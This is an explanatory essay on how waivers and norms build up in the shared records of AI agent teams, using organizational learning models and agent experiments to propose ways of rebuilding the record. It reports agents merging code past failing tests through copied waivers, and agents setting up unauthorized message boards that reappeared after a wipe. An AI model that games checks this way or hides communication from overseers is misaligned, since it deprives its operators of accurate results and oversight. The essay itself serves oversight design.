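The example also assumes that drift grows at a constant rate, but written waivers probably encourage more waivers. If each unit in the record adds a fifth of a unit to the drift of every later session, recorded drift reaches about 31 units after 50 sessions instead of 10, even with a reset after each session. Restoring the record every 10 sessions would still keep recorded drift below 2.5 units, so restoration helps more if recorded drift causes further drift.

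### March's model of members and their code

Constant turnover might correct the record without any restoration, if newcomers improved the rules they found. The classic model of this process is in March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, which simulates an organization whose members adopt its official beliefs while those beliefs adapt to the members. The model has three ingredients:

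- **Reality** consists of 30 points, each with a value of 1 or −1 that the simulation picks at random.
- **Members**, of whom there are 50, each hold a belief about every point, which can be 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion).
- **The code** is the organization's official belief about every point. It starts at 0 throughout.

In each period, members learn from the code. Wherever a member disagrees with one of the code's positions, the member switches to that position with probability p₁.

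The code also adapts to the members, but only to those whose beliefs match reality on more points than the code does. If most of this better-informed group disagrees with the code on some point, the code switches to their view with probability

1 − (1 − p₂)^k

where k is the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If five of seven disagree, k is 3, and with p₂ at 0.5 the code switches 87.5% of the time.

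Nobody in the model observes reality directly. Knowledge improves only because the code copies better-informed members and everyone copies the code, including its errors. Eventually all members and the code agree, whether or not they are right, and learning stops. The organization's knowledge ends up more accurate if members adopt the code slowly, because the code can improve only by copying people who still differ from it.

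March then added turnover by giving each member a fixed chance of leaving in every period and being replaced by someone with random beliefs. When members adopted the code quickly (p₁ = 0.9), moderate turnover made the code more accurate after 20 periods, although recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. The improvement came from the recruits' diversity. When members adopted the code slowly, turnover made the code less accurate, because people left before they had learned much.

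Turnover mattered more when reality changed. March gave each point a 2% chance of flipping per period. Without turnover, the code became more accurate for a while, then became no better than chance because everyone agreed on beliefs that were going out of date. With 10% turnover per period, it stayed moderately accurate.

Rodan rebuilt the simulation and also found that a little turnover helps but too much does harm. The best turnover rate raised knowledge by an average of 8% in a stable environment and 42% in a changing one. In the stable environment, the best rate was only about 1% of members per period.

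### Newcomers who adopt the code at once

Unlike March's recruits, new instances of one AI model usually read the record before doing anything else, and they all start with much the same beliefs. Adding each difference to March's model shows how much of the benefit depends on it.

Suppose the code is right on 20 of the 30 points and wrong on 10. A recruit with random beliefs is right on about 10, so hardly any recruit is more accurate than the code on arrival. But a recruit may adopt most of the code and keep one or two correct beliefs where the code is wrong. With p₁ at 0.9, about 9% of recruits will be more accurate than the code after one period. If five of the 50 members leave each period, the organization gets a recruit like this roughly every two periods.

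If p₁ is 1 for newcomers and they read the code before it next adapts to its members, every newcomer agrees with the code on all 30 points, including the 10 it has wrong. No member is right on more points than the code, so the code never changes, even if the organization replaces all its members every period. Newcomers can contribute only on points where the code has no position.

The other difference is that recruits all start with the same beliefs, which limits correction even if they again adopt the code gradually. A random recruit has a one in three chance of being right about any given point, so among ten independent recruits there is a 98% chance that at least one is right. Ten identical recruits are all right or all wrong about it, and so are their replacements. Turnover can therefore help correct the code only on points where their shared belief is right.

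With both changes, the code learns nothing from turnover on any point where it already has a position. March expected something like this, warning that turnover would be a much less useful source of new ideas if recruits were closer to the code.

Real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly. Two instances with the same context can still make different choices, because software picks a model's words partly at random. Some models also resist some norms. In the experiments with invented group histories, *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 conformed fully to what it read and gave others' behaviour more weight than its own. Claude Opus 5.5 copied a group's generosity towards outsiders but refused to copy favouritism towards its own side. Such resistance may not help in the shop, because waiving a flaky test seems much more innocent than favouritism.

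Newcomers may also pick up accidental habits along with the norm, as they did in *Reading the Room*. In the shop, newcomers could copy one instance's careless phrase, such as "as with the payment test", until it became the accepted reason for a waiver.

March's code improves because it adapts only to better-informed members. The shop's record also lacks this filter, since any agent in the shop can add a waiver, whether or not the waiver is right. Rodan tried a version in which the code adapted to the longest-serving members instead, and the organization learned nothing. A waiver file has a similar weakness if agents rely most on the oldest entries because other agents cite them often.

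Another of Rodan's results suggests a partial remedy. Members of the simulated organization sometimes changed a belief at random. This helped little when they could change only beliefs on which the code had no position, and not at all in organizations whose members adopted the code quickly. It helped much more when they could change any belief, provided they didn't do so too often. The shop could therefore have agents fully investigate one in ten failures, chosen at random, even when a waiver covers them. This would base some of the record on direct observation, as when Jacobs and Campbell's newcomers looked at the light for themselves.

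### Norms passed between generations of agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was an early test of what language-model agents pass on to their successors. Groups of 12 agents played a game in which a gift was worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The researchers repeated this for ten generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish agents that gave too little, while GPT-4o agents became less and less trusting. These models are now old, and results varied even between runs of the same model, but the experiment showed that strategies could build up across generations and that the model affected which ones did.

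*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) shows how strongly selection can narrow a population of agents. Each new agent inherited a slightly altered copy of an existing agent's prompt. When the market favoured agents that used few tokens, token use fell, but so did accuracy. In eight of ten such runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, compared with none of the ten runs without selection. The shop's scheduler counts merges, so it might similarly favour quick waivers over slow investigations.

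Like prompts, shared files can carry norms. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world where agents leave objects for others to find, agents wrote down norms and reused what earlier agents had made. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) has agents propose norms and vote on them, and the software shows everyone the winning norm before the next round. A team that lets agents edit its instruction file has a similar process without the vote.

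Agents that behave alike in these experiments don't necessarily share a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a social norm also depends on what members expect of one another. Two instances with the same weights may waive the same test because each would have done so alone. The shop can distinguish this from a shared norm by checking whether the behaviour stops when the record changes.

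A norm can be harder to remove than to establish. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how likely an agent is to adopt a claim as more of its peers endorse it. The probability stayed low at first, then rose steeply past a threshold that depended partly on how plausible the claim was. Once a group reached consensus, the consensus sustained itself. If written waivers count as endorsements, removing ten of the shop's forty might leave the number well above the threshold and change almost nothing.

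### What a chain of notes loses

Useful lessons are more fragile. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Some of the lamps show how to set the dials, and pressing the buttons wrongly can end the game. An agent given a 300-character statement of the rules wins almost every time, while an agent that knows nothing fails.

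Liu compared one agent that played eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played once. Each agent in the chain received only a 300-character note from its predecessor. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight generations, a chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four games.

Liu then separated the possible causes of the loss. When each successor got the complete record of earlier games, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself reduce performance. Shortening the record to 300 characters caused some of the loss, but most of it came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writer could read the record of every earlier game, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. For GPT-6.1 Sol, these notes contained 47% of a world's rules,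 compared with 24% for ordinary notes.

The writer can spot some rules only by comparing several games. An agent that has seen one game and a short note can't do this, and its successor will have even less information. Asking the writer to give evidence, revise the old note or keep a structured ledger made little difference.

Liu tested facts about a world, not norms, but the result matters for any team whose record consists of summaries of summaries. "Waive it" is short, and agents can copy it intact through any number of notes without understanding it. A lesson about when refunds go out twice may require evidence from five different sessions. Agents that rewrite the record in small steps could therefore lose that lesson while still passing on the habit of waiving.

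### Rebuilding the record

Agents should be able to read the shop's original rule against merging while a test fails, but only a person should be able to change it. The list of required tests needs the same protection. Otherwise an agent could get around the rule by marking the refund test as optional.

Exceptions belong in a separate file, where each entry has an author, a reason and an end date. An entry might read:

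> Refund test failures between 02:00 and 02:15 can be ignored because the payment provider shuts down its test system then, according to its published schedule. The test must be rerun before merging. Session 1184 wrote this waiver without having read or relied on any earlier one. The waiver expires on 17 May.

The author's name is of little use when every author is the same model, so the entry also records what the session had read. A judgement by an instance that had seen forty waivers is weaker evidence than one by an instance that had seen none. The entry also lists the earlier waivers it relies on. If someone finds that the shop's first waiver was a mistake, the software can reopen every entry that cites it, directly or through other entries.

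Expiry limits how many exceptions can pile up. If agents write one waiver every two days, the file contains about 180 after a year when waivers never expire, but only about seven are in force at any time when each lasts 14 days. This works only if renewal requires fresh evidence. Signing and recording waivers is not enough, since NASA did both. An agent that can renew a waiver by citing the expired one will do so indefinitely. After a second renewal, the question should go to a person, who can have the test repaired or openly change the standard.

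The team then rebuilds the working rules, the instructions and advice that agents use every day. Liu's results support writing them from the full logs each time instead of editing the latest version, as do other experiments. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, agents that kept rewriting their memory in place were right 43.2% of the time. Adding new lessons without rewriting old ones raised this to 50.0%, and using the raw records without summaries raised it to 76.6%.

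Wang and colleagues' agents go further and store no rules. They keep records of past tasks and outcomes, write advice for the current task if it seems useful, and discard it afterwards. Across three models and three simulated settings (household chores, online shopping and science experiments), these agents succeeded 5 to 19 percentage points more often than agents that stored their rules. Some of this gain may come from another feature of the system, which used past results to choose what kind of advice to write.

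However, the shop's logs include three months of merges after failed tests, and an instance that draws rules from them may conclude that this is how the shop works. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method allows this. The shop should therefore take its rules only from the protected standard and use the logs only for facts. An instance can learn from the logs that an agent merged after a failed test, but to find out whether the failure was harmless, it has to check what happened next, such as whether customers got refunds twice.

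A fresh instance that hasn't read the waiver file should correct the shared record. Before the new record takes effect, the team stops all running instances, saves the old record and removes copies of the norm from templates and code comments. It then starts new instances, so that no old instance can write the norm back.

### Comparing the new rules with the standard

Finally, the team compares its working rules with the standard. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes an automatic measure:

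drift at time T = distance between E(M_T) and E(K)

M_T is the agent's memory at that time, K is a trusted reference text, and E converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This takes little enough compute to run every night, but it could miss the changes that matter most here. For example, "merge only if all tests pass" and "merge only if nearly all tests pass" would probably get very similar numbers.

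It is safer for someone to go through the old working rules one by one and look for the basis of each.

| Rule in the old record | Basis | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No merging while a test fails | The standard | Keep it |
| A failure that resembles an old one may pass | Earlier waivers only | Remove it |
| Ignore refund-test failures between 02:00 and 02:15 | The provider's schedule | Make it an exception with an end date |
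| Wait 30 seconds between refunds | The log of a near miss | Keep it as a lesson |

This comparison covers what the agents read, so the team still needs to repeat the swap test to see what they do.

### Keeping the safety lessons

Two of the useful rules in the table have no basis in the original standard. If the shop had restored the version from before the first waiver, it would have lost both, and customers might soon have received double refunds again.

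Management researchers have long argued that organizations need to forget some things. *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting*, by Easterby-Smith and Lyles, argues that forgetting can benefit a company in the right circumstances. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the example of bad habits that a company picks up from a partner and must separate from knowledge worth keeping. This is difficult when both are recorded as one-line notes whose history is gone.

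If the team wrongly removes a precaution, the company may lose money, whereas wrongly removing a permission only leads somebody to investigate a harmless failure. A sensible default is therefore to cancel any entry that permits what the standard forbids unless someone can produce evidence for it, and to keep any entry that requires extra care until someone has shown that it isn't needed.

This default can be wrong about both precautions and permissions. Precautions also accumulate, and one such as "never change the refund code" could prevent a repair that the shop needs. Some permissions exist for safety reasons. Suppose an agent wrote "skip the refund test at night" because the test sends real refunds when the provider's test system is down. Cancelling that entry would enforce the rule on testing but send out real refunds every night. Someone therefore has to look for the reason behind an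 entry before removing it, and the best place to look is the original session's log.

An automatic test protects a lesson better than a note does. If a test fails whenever two refunds go out within 30 seconds, the lesson is kept even when the notes are rewritten, and an agent that removes the delay will immediately see the test fail. The test needs a comment about the near miss, or a later agent may dismiss it as flaky. Lessons that depend on judgement, such as when to phone a customer, will still have to be notes.

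The old record should go into an archive that working agents can't search but people can consult if the team later repeats an old mistake. Before the new record takes effect, the team can also check for lost lessons by giving the same past near misses to fresh instances with the old record and with the new one, then counting how many each group handles safely. The failures in the swap test can't replace these cases, because a record could produce no waivers and still lack the refund delay.

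### When the behaviour returns anyway

In July 2026 OpenAI wiped a shared store that agents had been using as an unauthorized message board and started new runs, but new unauthorized boards appeared within about a day, according to METR. Neither the old instances nor the old record can explain the new boards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points to habits from multi-agent training and to very hard tasks with no safe way to give up.

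Repeated cleaning may also select for whatever is hardest to remove. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson suggests this about groups of misbehaving agents, arguing that those that survive will tend to be more persistent and better hidden. This is speculative, but a mild form of the effect could occur in the shop even if no agent tries to hide anything. After several restorations, the remaining traces of the norm will be in places nobody thought to restore, such as test names.

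If waivers return even after the team has searched those places too, the team should change what agents gain from using waivers. The scheduler could give no credit for a merge that needed a waiver, and full credit for an investigation even if it delays the merge. Agents also need an acceptable way to stop when they can't find the cause of a failure, such as passing the case to a person without losing credit for their work.
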